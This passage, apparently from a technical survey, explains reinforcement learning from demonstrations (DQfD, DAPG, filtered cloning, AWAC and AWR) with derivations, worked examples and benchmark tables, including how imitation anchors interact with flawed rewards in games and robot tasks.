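$J_1$ is the squared distance from the one-step target above, except that the current network picks the best next action and an older copy of the network supplies its value, which reduces overestimation. $J_{10}$ does the same with a target that adds up ten steps of actual rewards before using an estimate, so one update carries the reward for an open door back to states ten steps earlier. $J_{L2}$ penalizes large network weights, which limits overfitting to a small set of recordings. Hester and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1 and $\lambda_3$ to 0.00001.

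After pre-training, the program starts to play and stores its own steps in the same memory, or *replay buffer*. When the buffer is full, new steps overwrite the program's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, still at full weight.

The demonstrations also get a sampling bonus. The program replays a step with probability proportional to $(|\delta| + \epsilon)^{0.4}$, where δ is the error in its value estimate when it last replayed that step, and ε is 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for its own steps. It replays a demonstrated step about 1.6 times as often as one of its own if the error is 0.5 for both, and about 16 times as often if the error is zero for both. The program therefore keeps replaying demonstrations long after the network has fitted them. On the hardest games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, it sampled them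 more and more often as it played, probably because it was reaching screens where they had become useful.

### DQfD on Atari games

For the experiments, a person played 42 randomly selected Atari games three to twelve times each, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a strong Q-learning program that had no demonstrations and with a network that only imitated the person's play.

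DQfD did better than the Q-learning baseline over the first million steps on 41 of the 42 games, and the baseline took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat pure imitation on 39 games. It also scored above the best human demonstration on 14 games, while pure imitation fell short on all 42. On 11 games, DQfD's score was the highest published until then for a comparable learning program.

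The long-run comparison is less favorable to demonstrations. The baseline without them scored higher on 22 of the 42 games when each program was measured by its best stretch of three million steps. The scores below are averages over such stretches.

| Game | Human demonstrations | DQfD | No demonstrations | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero* | 35,155–99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
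| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 32,300–34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| *Private Eye* | 70,375–74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| *Road Runner* | 8,400–20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| *Video Pinball* | 8,409–32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program without demonstrations hardly ever scores, while DQfD scored thousands of points, about a seventh of the human demonstrator's score. In *Video Pinball*, where the demonstrator scored far below the baseline's eventual level, DQfD scored less than a fifth as much as the baseline. Hester and colleagues didn't test whether the margin loss caused that shortfall.

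Earlier Q-learning programs clipped every reward to 1, so in *Private Eye* a reward of 25,000 points counted the same as a reward of 10. To bring the program's objective closer to the person's, Hester and colleagues instead trained all the programs on $\mathrm{sign}(r) \cdot \log(1 + |r|)$ and reported ordinary game scores. With natural logarithms, a reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and a reward of 25,000 becomes 10.1. This is still a proxy reward, because five rewards of 10 now add up to more than one reward of 25,000.

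In *Road Runner*, learning programs usually reach superhuman scores through a score exploit that looks very different from human play. The human demonstrator's best score was 20,200, and the game had the smallest set of recordings, 5,574 steps. DQfD led the baseline for the first 36 million steps and then matched it at around 50,000 points. Hester and colleagues don't describe how DQfD was playing by then, but it had probably found the exploit too, since its score was two and a half times the best demonstration and level with programs that use the exploit. If so, a permanent imitation loss sped up early learning but didn't keep the learner playing like a human.

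### How much the margin loss contributes

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q\*bert* with parts of the method removed. Without the margin loss, the program started much lower and improved more slowly, as expected from the argument about uncorrected values. Removing the ten-step loss hurt the starting performance nearly as much. They also compared DQfD with three earlier ways of using the same recordings. One filled the replay buffer with demonstrations at the start and let the program overwrite them, and another mixed demonstrations into every batch. Neither had an imitation loss, and both did much worse than DQfD. The third, which used an ordinary classification loss in place of the margin loss, came closer.

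A year later, *Observe and Look Further* (2018) reported a different result for a stronger learner descended from DQfD. This learner beat the best expert episode on 34 games. In tests on six games, removing the demonstrations badly hurt performance where rewards were sparse, but removing only the imitation loss made no significant difference. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the loss was applied to a single expert trajectory. There is therefore stronger evidence that demonstrations help by supplying rewarded experience than that they help by pulling the learner toward the expert's actions.

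In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) object that the margin loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. Suppose that in some recorded state the demonstrated action is truly worth 2.0 and another action is truly worth 2.5. If the network minimizes the squared error of each value plus the margin loss, all with equal weight, it learns a value of 2.5 for the demonstrated action and 2.0 for the better one, so the learner keeps choosing the worse action. If the better action were worth 3.5, its learned value would be 3.0 and the learner would choose it. In this simplified case, the learner adopts an improvement only if it is worth at least 1 more than the demonstrated action, however much it practices.

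DQfD beat every demonstration on 14 games, so this obstacle isn't general. The learner can still make large improvements, and it can improve in states the demonstrator never reached, where the margin loss doesn't apply.

### Adding a cloning gradient that fades

Most robot controllers have continuous actions, so a margin loss has no list of alternative actions whose values it can lower. The usual approach is to train a policy directly and add the behavior cloning gradient to its updates. The best-known version is demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), which Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. They trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints on four tasks: moving a ball, turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail. Each task had 25 demonstrations. A previously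 trained program produced those for the pen task, and people recorded the rest in virtual reality.

DAPG starts by cloning the demonstrations. The clones usually failed. In the hammering task, the clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The recordings show how to hit the nail, but that information is of little use until the hand can hold the hammer properly, and by then a learner that used the recordings only for its starting point has nothing left to consult. DAPG therefore keeps the recordings in every later update:

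$$g = \sum_{\text{own steps}} \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{\text{recorded steps}} \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, w_k$$

The left-hand sum is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. The right-hand sum is the cloning gradient with weight $w_k$ at iteration $k$. Ideally, the weight would be each recorded action's own advantage, but estimating that would take extra attempts from the recorded states. Rajeswaran and colleagues use a rough substitute:

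$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^k \times \max A$$

where the maximum runs over the learner's own latest steps. If the largest advantage is 2, every recorded action initially counts as if it had an advantage of 0.2. With the largest advantage unchanged, the weight halves about every 13.5 iterations. The reasoning is that the demonstrator's actions are at first at least as good as the learner's, but would bias a learner that has caught up. Results didn't depend much on the exact constants.

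The comparison below gives the robot time each method needed to reach 90% success. DAPG received a reward only for completing the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning received a hand-designed reward for partial progress, because with the completion reward it learned nothing except on the pen task, where it took 322 hours.

| Task | DAPG | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 hours | 98 hours |
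| Hammering | 6.1 hours | 50 hours |
| Opening a door | 4.7 hours | 16.2 hours |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 hours | 96 hours |

The door task reached 90% at iteration 42, when the cloning coefficient had fallen to about 12% of its starting value.

The learned movements differed as well. Policies trained on the hand-designed reward gripped the hammer oddly and twisted the wrist to undo the latch, and they often failed when the object's size or mass changed. DAPG's policies moved in a way that looked human, and they coped with more variation. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that people's strategies are robust in ways that are hard to write into a reward. Here, the demonstrations supplied some of what the designers wanted but had left out of the reward.

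Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the approach on a real three-fingered hand. They recorded 20 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's fingers by hand, and these demonstrations were slow and far from optimal. The demonstrations cut the time to reach ten successes out of ten from 7.4 to 3.0 hours for turning a valve and from 4.1 to 1.5 hours for flipping a box. The valve policy handled changes in the starting position better than one trained without demonstrations, but handled added sensor and motor noise worse.

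Neither comparison separates the effect of the added gradient from that of the initial cloning, since DAPG has both and the baseline has neither. In *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy*, Arunachalam, Silwal and colleagues (2022) compared DAPG with cloning followed by plain reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks for a four-fingered hand, and both reached high success rates. Their reward measured the distance to the goal at every step, so the learner always had some guidance. The added gradient probably matters more when the reward arrives only at the end and the cloned policy can't reach the goal on its own.

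### Imitating only where the critic agrees

A decaying weight treats all recordings alike. It fades the person's clever recovery from a bad grasp as fast as the needless re-gripping. Nair and colleagues proposed a filter that decides separately for each recorded step. Their policy $\pi(s)$ outputs a single action, and the cloning loss is the squared distance from the recorded one:

$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \left\| \pi(s_i) - a_i \right\|^2 \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[ Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right]$$

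The last factor is 1 if the critic scores the recorded action above the learner's own and 0 otherwise. If the critic scores the recorded action at 0.6 and the learner's at 0.5, the learner imitates. Once the learner's action scores 0.7, the imitation loss for that step is 0. With an accurate critic, this removes the objection to the margin loss, because the learner stops imitating when its own action is better.

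They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to stack up to six blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The "sparse" reward in the table required every block to be in place, while the "step" reward increased with each block placed. Every method that used reinforcement learning also used *hindsight experience replay*, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever it achieved. In some runs, the arm started part of its practice from states in the middle of a demonstration, which is possible in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

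| Blocks and reward | Filtered loss | Filtered loss, recorded starts | Clone only | Clone, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – |

These are medians of each run's best result, over five runs for three blocks, two runs for four and five blocks, and one run for six blocks. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded on the stacking tasks where it was tested. It also failed to lift a single block to a target in the air. It did learn to push a block, in about four times as many steps as the filtered method, and to slide a puck, in about twice as many.

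The last column differs sharply from what Arunachalam and colleagues found. Nair and colleagues explain that their policy began as a clone while their critic began untrained. The policy update follows the critic's gradient, which was meaningless at first, so the first round of training destroyed the cloned behavior. Training the critic beforehand on stored data didn't fix this. Keeping a cloning loss on during those early updates gives the policy a reliable training signal while the critic improves.

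Without the cloning loss, but with the demonstrations still in memory, the learner learned about half as fast with three blocks and never succeeded on the taller towers. With four blocks and the step reward, it placed one more block and then stopped, because adding another risked knocking over the tower and losing reward already earned. The cloning loss pushed the policy past this point because the human demonstrator always kept building.

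Evidence for the filter itself is weaker. The filter sped up learning with three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers. Nair and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the step reward, which already gives a strong signal, so the learner depends less on the demonstrations and their flaws do less harm.

*SCAPE* (2021), a method for learning how stiffly a robot should hold its joints, used the filter because many of its demonstrations were poor, and a weight that only declines would still have taught the robot to copy them. But the filter is either fully on or fully off for a given step, which tends to make the gradients oscillate. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every result with the filter was worse than the corresponding result with a smoothly decreasing weight. The paper attributes this to the abrupt switching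 and to the critic's mistakes early in training, when the learner most needs guidance.

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) loosens the filter with a tolerance ε, so that the learner imitates whenever

$$Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i)) - \epsilon \left| Q(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right|$$

With ε = 0.2, a learner whose own action is worth 0.7 still imitates any recorded action worth more than 0.56. A small error in the critic no longer switches off the loss, but the learner also keeps copying actions that are slightly worse than its own.

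### When the critic is wrong

No tolerance will help if the critic is badly wrong. Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, study simulated cancer treatment, where a policy sets the daily drug dose and a cure means keeping the tumor below 5% of its maximum size for 200 consecutive days. They used optimal control theory to write a controller that waits, then doses heavily, then holds a precise maintenance dose. A clone of this controller cured all 30 simulated patients, but fine-tuning the clone with a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together reduced the cure rate to zero within 1,000 updates.

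Dimitrov and Spigler added an anchor equal to β times the squared difference between the learner's dose and the clone's, but the policy still collapsed at every β they tried (0.1, 1 and 10). The critic from a collapsed run without an anchor rated the collapsed policy's dose above the controller's in 96% of states along the controller's successful path. They didn't test a filter, but with that critic it would have switched off imitation in those states, even though the controller was right.

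A squared penalty is also weak against small departures. On a dose scale from 0 to 1, moving the dose by 0.1 adds only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the loss at the strongest setting, β = 10, whereas the critic overrated the wrong dose by 1.26 on average. This may be why even that setting failed, especially in the maintenance phase, where the exact dose matters and the critic's error was largest. Dimitrov and Spigler caution that their evidence is consistent with a critic-driven collapse but doesn't prove it. The result comes from one simulated problem with one hand-designed reward, so it doesn't refute the successes on robot hands, but it shows that using a critic to determine when to stop imitating isn't safe unless somebody has checked its estimates on the recordings.

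A critic trained in separate rounds can be more useful. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses one to select which data a robot policy should clone over six rounds. Skipping the selection in the first two rounds lowered success after round two from 77.5% to 50% on inserting a rod and from 100% to 82.5% on stacking. Once the selection resumed, the final success rates differed by at most 2.5 percentage points. In this setting the critic helped most in the early rounds, the opposite of what the 2023 comparison would suggest.

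### Letting contact decide when to fade

The decay in DAPG depends only on the number of iterations. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *EaDex*, tie it to what the robot has learned. They record a person's hands with a single depth camera and transfer the movements to three kinds of robot hand, which must open a box, a waffle iron and a mixer in simulation. Such recordings are cheap but noisy. The training reward includes one term for matching the person's hand positions and another for matching the commands that would reproduce them. The weights on both terms shrink by a fixed factor each time the robot has been making good contact with the object for a while and its attempts last long enough. There is a pause between reductions, and the weights don't fall below a set minimum.

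The success rate averaged 23.5% with fixed weights and 36.5% with decaying weights across the nine combinations of hand and object. The training was otherwise identical, so the decay accounts for the difference. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to noise in the recordings, which a robot with fixed weights keeps imitating after it has learned to do better. They didn't compare their contact-based trigger with a simple schedule like DAPG's, so how much the trigger contributed is unknown.

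On a public set of higher-quality recordings, decay raised the scores on three objects from 9% to 58%, 9% to 23% and 28% to 35%. This comparison is less reliable because the lower scores come from an earlier paper by another group and the 58% score varied by 28 points between runs. A later section covers when to release an anchor in general.

Unlike the other methods here, *EaDex* puts its imitation terms in the reward. These terms compare the robot's movement, in the states it reaches itself, with the person's movement at the corresponding moment.

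### Cloning the learner's own best attempts

If old demonstrations hold back a learner that has overtaken them, another option is to replace them. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, fine-tuned a pretrained robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. The cloning buffer for each task started with ten demonstrations. They added each successful attempt that took no more steps than the longest demonstration, assuming that faster successes are better.

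The cloning loss has a constant weight, while the weight on the reinforcement learning loss rises as $\tanh(t/40{,}000)$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, so training starts as pure imitation. The reinforcement learning weight reaches 0.76 after 40,000 steps and 0.96 after 80,000, which gives the critic time to improve before its estimates affect the policy much.

Reinforcement learning with the cloning loss averaged 93% success on ten simulated tasks. Supervised training reached 70% with the same ten demonstrations per task and 89% with 100. Reinforcement learning without the cloning loss averaged only 24% and failed completely on half of the tasks. The fine-tuned policies were also faster than the supervised ones. In the window-opening task, the supervised policy raised the arm before lowering it to push, while the fine-tuned policy went straight to the handle and took nearly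 half as many steps.

Wang and colleagues tested the buffer on an object-pushing task, where the full method succeeded 77% of the time. When the buffer held only the ten original demonstrations, reinforcement learning improved performance only marginally. Adding the robot's attempts without the length limit reduced performance by roughly 10%. The benefit therefore came from both updating the buffer and restricting which attempts entered it. Weighting the two losses equally throughout training slowed learning but led to a similar final result.

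This works well when the demonstrations are mediocre, but it gives up protection against a flawed reward. Any attempt that quickly earns the reward for success can enter the buffer. If rattling the hinge sensor registers as an open door, the rattling attempts will be short and "successful", and the cloning loss will reinforce them. DQfD avoids this danger because it never imitates its own play.

### Outside the recorded states

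The margin loss, DAPG's cloning gradient and the filtered loss all apply only to states in the demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues describe DAPG's added term as keeping the policy close to the experts' actions in the states the experts visited. In all other states, these terms affect the learner only through the network's generalization from similar states, and nobody can set how strongly it generalizes.

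To get from a recorded state to an unrecorded one, the learner has to do something the demonstrator didn't, and the imitation loss penalizes that step. With continuous movements, the penalty can be small. Suppose the recorded command moves the gripper 10 millimeters along the door and the learner's command moves it 12. A squared loss adds only a small penalty for the difference, but after ten such steps the gripper is 20 millimeters from where the person's was. If a few more steps take it to a place where leaning on the frame sets off the hinge sensor, the learner can collect the false reward there for the rest of the attempt with no further penalty from the imitation loss. A KL penalty would penalize the learner at every step there, provided the reference policy was sensible in that place.

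This matters more for faulty rewards than for exploration. A learner that can't yet do the task benefits from guidance along the demonstrated path, which the recordings cover, but a learner exploiting a flaw in the reward has usually left that path. *Road Runner* fits this pattern if DQfD did find the exploit, since 5,574 recorded steps cover very few of the states a program encounters in tens of millions of steps of play.

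The loss can easily be applied to more states, but this changes what it anchors the policy to. *QF3* (2026) trains its policy to reproduce every action in the replay buffer, including the learner's own, and ignores the critic's feedback on actions too far from those in the buffer. This keeps the policy where the critic has data and its estimates are most reliable, which addresses the failure that Dimitrov and Spigler suspect. But as training continues, the buffer fills with the learner's actions, so the loss keeps the policy close to its own recent behavior. The policy can then gradually drift any distance from the demonstrator.

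## Weighting recorded actions by their advantage

An imitation loss and a reward objective can conflict, and someone has to choose how much weight each gets. Advantage weighting merges them into one cloning loss, in which actions with a higher estimated advantage count for more. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced a well-known version for robots, advantage-weighted actor-critic. Ashvin Nair had earlier led the work on the filtered cloning loss, which either includes or excludes each action, and AWAC in effect replaces that binary choice with a continuous weight.

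### The drop when practice begins

AWAC is designed to train a policy on recordings first and then keep improving it through practice. To find out why existing methods did this badly, Nair and colleagues tested them on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The recordings were 15 demonstrations by a trained program, with an average return of 9,962, and 100 weaker runs by a program trained to imitate those demonstrations. Such an imitator has an average return of about 2,500.

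DAPG estimates advantages only from the learner's latest attempts, and it improved about ten times more slowly than methods that reuse all stored experience through a critic. Soft actor-critic, a standard method of this kind, was faster but gained almost nothing from the recordings. When it started from a cloned policy, its performance dropped as soon as fine-tuning began, and it then did about as well as a learner starting from scratch.

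The paper attributes this to uncorrected value estimates for actions missing from the recordings. DQfD's margin loss addresses the same problem when the agent chooses from a short list of actions.

One way to prevent the drop is to keep the learner near the recorded behavior, as BEAR does, a method for learning from fixed datasets. BEAR did better before fine-tuning but then improved very slowly, and loosening its constraint brought back the drop. Methods of this kind train a separate network to model the recorded behavior. On HalfCheetah, that model fitted the data worse and worse during fine-tuning, as new data from the changing learner mixed with the old recordings. This may explain the slow progress, since a constraint built on a poor model can hold the learner to the wrong behavior, but the only evidence is that the poor fit and the slow progress occurred together.

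### From a KL limit to a weighted cloning loss

AWAC keeps the constraint but needs no behavior model. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of actions in the replay buffer. In each state, the aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_D) \le \epsilon$$

A Lagrange multiplier β, which the paper writes as λ, turns the limit into a price. A second multiplier α makes the probabilities sum to one:

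$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) A(s,a) + \beta \left[ \epsilon - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_D) \right] + \alpha \Big[ 1 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big]$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

$$A(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)} - \beta - \alpha = 0$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)} \, \pi_D(a \mid s) \, \exp\!\left( \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta} \right)$$

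where $Z(s)$ collects everything that doesn't depend on the action. The appendix to *AWAC* prints the derivative with the signs of its β terms reversed, but its solution is correct and agrees with the one that Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, had derived for AWAC's predecessor.

The formula also gives the learner's final policy in the worn-latch example, if the buffer contains only the clone's actions. The clone lifts 10% of the time and succeeds on 55% of doors, so lifting has an advantage of +0.45 and pressing has an advantage of −0.05. At β = 0.3, the exponentials are 4.48 for lifting and 0.85 for pressing. Multiplying them by the clone's probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, and rescaling gives a policy that lifts 37% of the time.

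A neural network can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly, so AWAC fits the network $\pi_\theta$ by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Averaging over actions from $\pi^*$ is the same as taking a weighted average over actions in the buffer, because $\pi^*$ is just $\pi_D$ times a weight. The fit therefore needs only samples. Dropping $Z(s)$, the network maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D} \left[ \exp\!\left( \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta} \right) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

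AWAC's policy update is behavior cloning with a weight on each recorded action. It uses reverse KL to define the target policy and forward KL to fit the network to that target. Using reverse KL for the fit as well would require the probability $\pi_D(a \mid s)$, and therefore a model of the behavior policy, which AWAC avoids.

| Advantage | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.72 | 28 |
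| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.036 |

At β = 1, an action with advantage +1 counts about seven times as much as one with −1. At β = 0.3, it counts nearly 800 times as much. With a very large β, all the weights approach 1, and the learner clones all the actions in the buffer, both good and bad.

Nair and colleagues used β = 0.3 for manipulation tasks and β = 1 for walking and running. The learner makes 25,000 updates on the recordings before it practices. Each update uses 1,024 steps drawn from a buffer that holds up to a million. The critic's target is the reward plus the discounted value of an action sampled from the current policy. Because the policy stays close to the data, that action is less likely to be unfamiliar, though it still can be.

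### Where new actions come from

Soft actor-critic moves its policy toward actions the critic scores highly, even if they have never been tried. AWAC trains its policy only on actions recorded in its buffer. A new action can enter the buffer only if the policy samples it during practice. If the action turns out well, the critic's estimate of it rises, and later updates train the policy to imitate it.

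Improvement therefore depends on how much the policy varies. Suppose the gripper's movement is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and each extra millimeter raises the advantage by $k$. Weighting this policy's own samples shifts its mean by $\sigma^2 k / \beta$. With σ = 2 mm, $k$ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the shift is 1.3 mm, but with σ = 1 mm it is only 0.3 mm. A nearly deterministic policy barely improves, even if the critic correctly rates a longer movement much higher.

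A policy trained to copy recorded actions can still produce an action that isn't in the recordings. If the demonstrator sometimes passes to the left of an obstacle and sometimes to the right, and both work, a single Gaussian fitted to both is centered on the obstacle.

### The anchor moves from the demonstrator to the learner

The KL limit restricts the policy's distance from $\pi_D$, which matches the demonstrator's behavior only while the buffer contains nothing but demonstrations. In AWAC's simulated-hand experiments, the buffer started with 25 human demonstrations and 500 runs by a behavior-cloned policy. If every demonstration and run lasts 200 steps, the demonstrations make up 4.8% of the buffer at the start and 0.6% after practice adds 800,000 steps.

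In the worn latch example, suppose the learner's own attempts replace everything in the buffer after each round of training. Each round then multiplies the odds of lifting by $e^{0.5/0.3}$, or about 5.3, so the learner lifts 37% of the time after the first round, 76% after the second and 94% after the third. With a fixed reference policy and the same β, the learner would stay at 37%. After $n$ complete replacements, the anchor to the original clone is only as strong as a fixed anchor with coefficient β/$n$.

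A real buffer keeps old data for longer, which slows the drift. Peng and colleagues varied the buffer in their related method from 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Small buffers sometimes made training unstable, while large ones made it steadier but could slow progress. They explain that $\pi_D$ changes slowly when the buffer is large, so the policy does too. Buffer size is thus in effect a second setting for the anchor's strength. Their derivation also implies that a past policy constrains the learner only in states that policy tended to visit, so in a state that only the learner has reached, the anchor consists entirely of the learner's own past policies.

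The drift is useful if lifting really opens the door. But if lifting only rattles the hinge sensor, AWAC gradually adopts an exploit that a fixed anchor would have held at 37%.

### AWAC on simulated and real robots

The main tests used the simulated five-fingered hand from the DAPG experiments, with a stricter reward. On the door task, DAPG's reward gave partial credit for how far the door was open, whereas AWAC's learner received −1 at every step until the door was fully open. The last column converts practice steps into robot time at the paper's rate of 100,000 steps in about 16 minutes.

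| Task | Clone of the demonstrations | AWAC after practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 73% | 98% | 2 hours |
| Opening a door | 10% | 95% | 2 hours |
| Moving a ball | 2% | 54% | 11 hours |

AWAC solved the pen task within about 20 minutes. Most of the other methods made some progress on the pen but mostly failed to solve the door and ball tasks in the time allowed. AWAC's results are impressive, given that the clones almost never succeeded on the ball task and the reward did not reflect partial progress.

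AWAC can also train on poor recordings. The following scores come from standard datasets for three simulated robots, with 0 for random behavior and 100 for a trained expert. A mediocre policy produced the "medium" data.

| Robot and recordings | Before practice | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 2.2 | 52.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| Hopper, random | 9.6 | 62.8 |
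| Hopper, medium | 72.0 | 91.0 |
| Walker, random | 5.1 | 11.7 |
| Walker, medium | 30.1 | 79.1 |

On HalfCheetah, the learner that started from random data overtook the one that started from mediocre data. The mediocre recordings may have limited the learner to a narrow, mediocre gait, while the random ones contained a wider choice of actions to weight. On the other two robots, however, the better recordings led to the better result.

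Nair and colleagues also trained three real robots. A three-fingered claw learned to turn a valve 180 degrees from 10 demonstrations and 200 runs by a clone. An arm learned to hook and open a drawer from 10 demonstrations and 500 clone runs, and a four-fingered hand learned to reposition an object from 19 demonstrations and 50 clone runs. On each robot, AWAC began practice at about the level of the best alternative and improved steadily, whereas soft actor-critic improved slowly or not at all, with or without a cloning loss. The paper reports these results as learning curves, so they are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for any particular success rate.

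### Advantage-weighted regression

AWAC's policy update is almost the same as that of advantage-weighted regression (AWR), by Peng and colleagues. AWR modifies reward-weighted regression, a 2007 method that weights each action by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the return that followed. AWR also reuses data from earlier attempts and subtracts the state's value from the return.

The subtraction matters because a return depends on the state as well as the action. Suppose an average action near the open door earns 0.9 and an average action at the start earns 0.4. At AWR's setting of β = 0.05, reward-weighted regression gives the action near the door about 22,000 times the weight of the one at the start, so the policy hardly learns what to do at the start. With the subtraction, both actions have an advantage of zero and get a weight of 1. On HalfCheetah, AWR reached a return of 9,136, against 1,400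 for reward-weighted regression and 9,297 for soft actor-critic. On a harder simulated humanoid, it reached only 4,996, against 8,048 for soft actor-critic.

AWR and AWAC differ mainly in their critics. As *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) explains, AWR's critic estimates the returns of the policy that collected the data. Suppose a recording shows the person pressing the lever correctly and then losing their grip, so the door stays shut. AWR gives that press a low weight because a failure followed it. AWAC's critic estimates what the current policy would achieve after the press. If the policy has since learned to keep its grip, the press gets a high weight, so the policy can still learn from the failed recording.

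AWAC learned much faster than AWR on HalfCheetah and outperformed it on the simulated hand, but it relies more on estimates. AWR calculates advantages mostly from observed rewards, which vary a lot from one attempt to the next but aren't subject to the errors a critic can make when estimating the value of an unfamiliar action.

### How critic errors affect the weights

If the critic overrates an action's advantage by $e$, the action's weight is too large by a factor of $\exp(e/\beta)$. An error of 0.5 multiplies the weight by 1.6 at β = 1, by 5.3 at β = 0.3 and by 22,000 at β = 0.05. An error of 1.26, the average for Dimitrov and Spigler's critic, would multiply the weight by about 67 at β = 0.3. An error shared by every action in a state does less harm because it changes the state's total weight but not which action the policy prefers there.

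Random errors in the critic's advantage estimates raise the average weight, because the exponential magnifies overestimates more than it shrinks underestimates. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average weight at β = 0.3 is 1.6 times too large. Actions with noisier estimates therefore tend to get extra weight.

A single bad estimate can dominate an update. Suppose the critic wrongly gives one action in a batch of 1,024 an advantage of 2, while the rest have 0. At β = 0.3, that action's weight is 786, or 43% of the batch's total. Peng and colleagues cap every weight at 20, which would cut its share to 2%. The cap also gives all very good actions the same weight, since at β = 0.3 every advantage above 0.9 reaches it. It doesn't help when the critic underrates a good action, which the learner then ignores.

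Dividing the weights by their total keeps the size of the update steady, but the bad estimate still has 43% of the influence. Nair and colleagues tried normalizing the weights within each state instead, by restoring the factor $Z(s)$ that the derivation dropped. When they estimated $Z(s)$ from ten sampled actions, success fell from 98% to 84% on the pen task, from 95% to zero on the door task and from 54% to zero on the ball task. They suggest that errors in estimating $Z(s)$ outweighed the benefit of the correction.

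Rejecting impossible value estimates also helps. In the simulated-hand tasks no reward is ever positive, so AWAC caps the critic's values at zero, which made training slightly more stable. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, combine the stored experience of several programs, each trained for one goal such as speed or energy efficiency, by cloning actions with capped exponential weights. A critic trained on one program's data may misjudge another program's actions, so they train critics for every goal on each program's data and score each action only with critics trained on the data it came from.

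### What later work has found

AWAC is no longer the fastest method on its own tasks, since the Gaussian-process anchor of Rudner and colleagues learned the door task sooner. But the problem AWAC addressed remains. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) found that policies from several newer methods for fixed datasets still often lose performance when soft actor-critic takes over. On a door task, the drop persisted even with more than ten million recorded steps, so more data alone doesn't fix it.

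They suggest that a "valley" of bad policies separates the good policies before and after fine-tuning. When they moved a network's parameters in a straight line from the first policy to the second, the reward usually fell and then recovered in tasks where fine-tuning had caused a drop. They acknowledge that training doesn't follow a straight line, so this evidence is only suggestive. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead traces failures to the critic, whose errors on the old recordings grow very large as its values diverge. Both explanations could be right, since a failing critic might lead the policy into the valley. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second critic and trains it on the learned policy before fine-tuning starts.

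de Lara and Shkurti also fine-tuned the same policies with AWR's weighted update. The figures below are the average shortfall from the best reward seen on each task, so lower is better. One set of policies comes from conservative Q-learning or its successor Cal-QL, which keep the critic's estimates low for unfamiliar actions. The other comes from SMAC, a method designed to make the critic compatible with later fine-tuning.

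| Task | Conservative start, soft actor-critic | Conservative start, AWR | SMAC start, soft actor-critic | SMAC start, AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 134.5 | 129.9 | 50.3 | 122.8 |
| Hopper | 293.7 | 533.7 | 386.3 | 353.0 |
| Kitchen | 467.1 | 343.7 | 131.4 | 340.6 |
| Pen | 8.0 | 28.8 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| Moving a ball | 98.1 | 99.0 | 62.8 | 98.3 |
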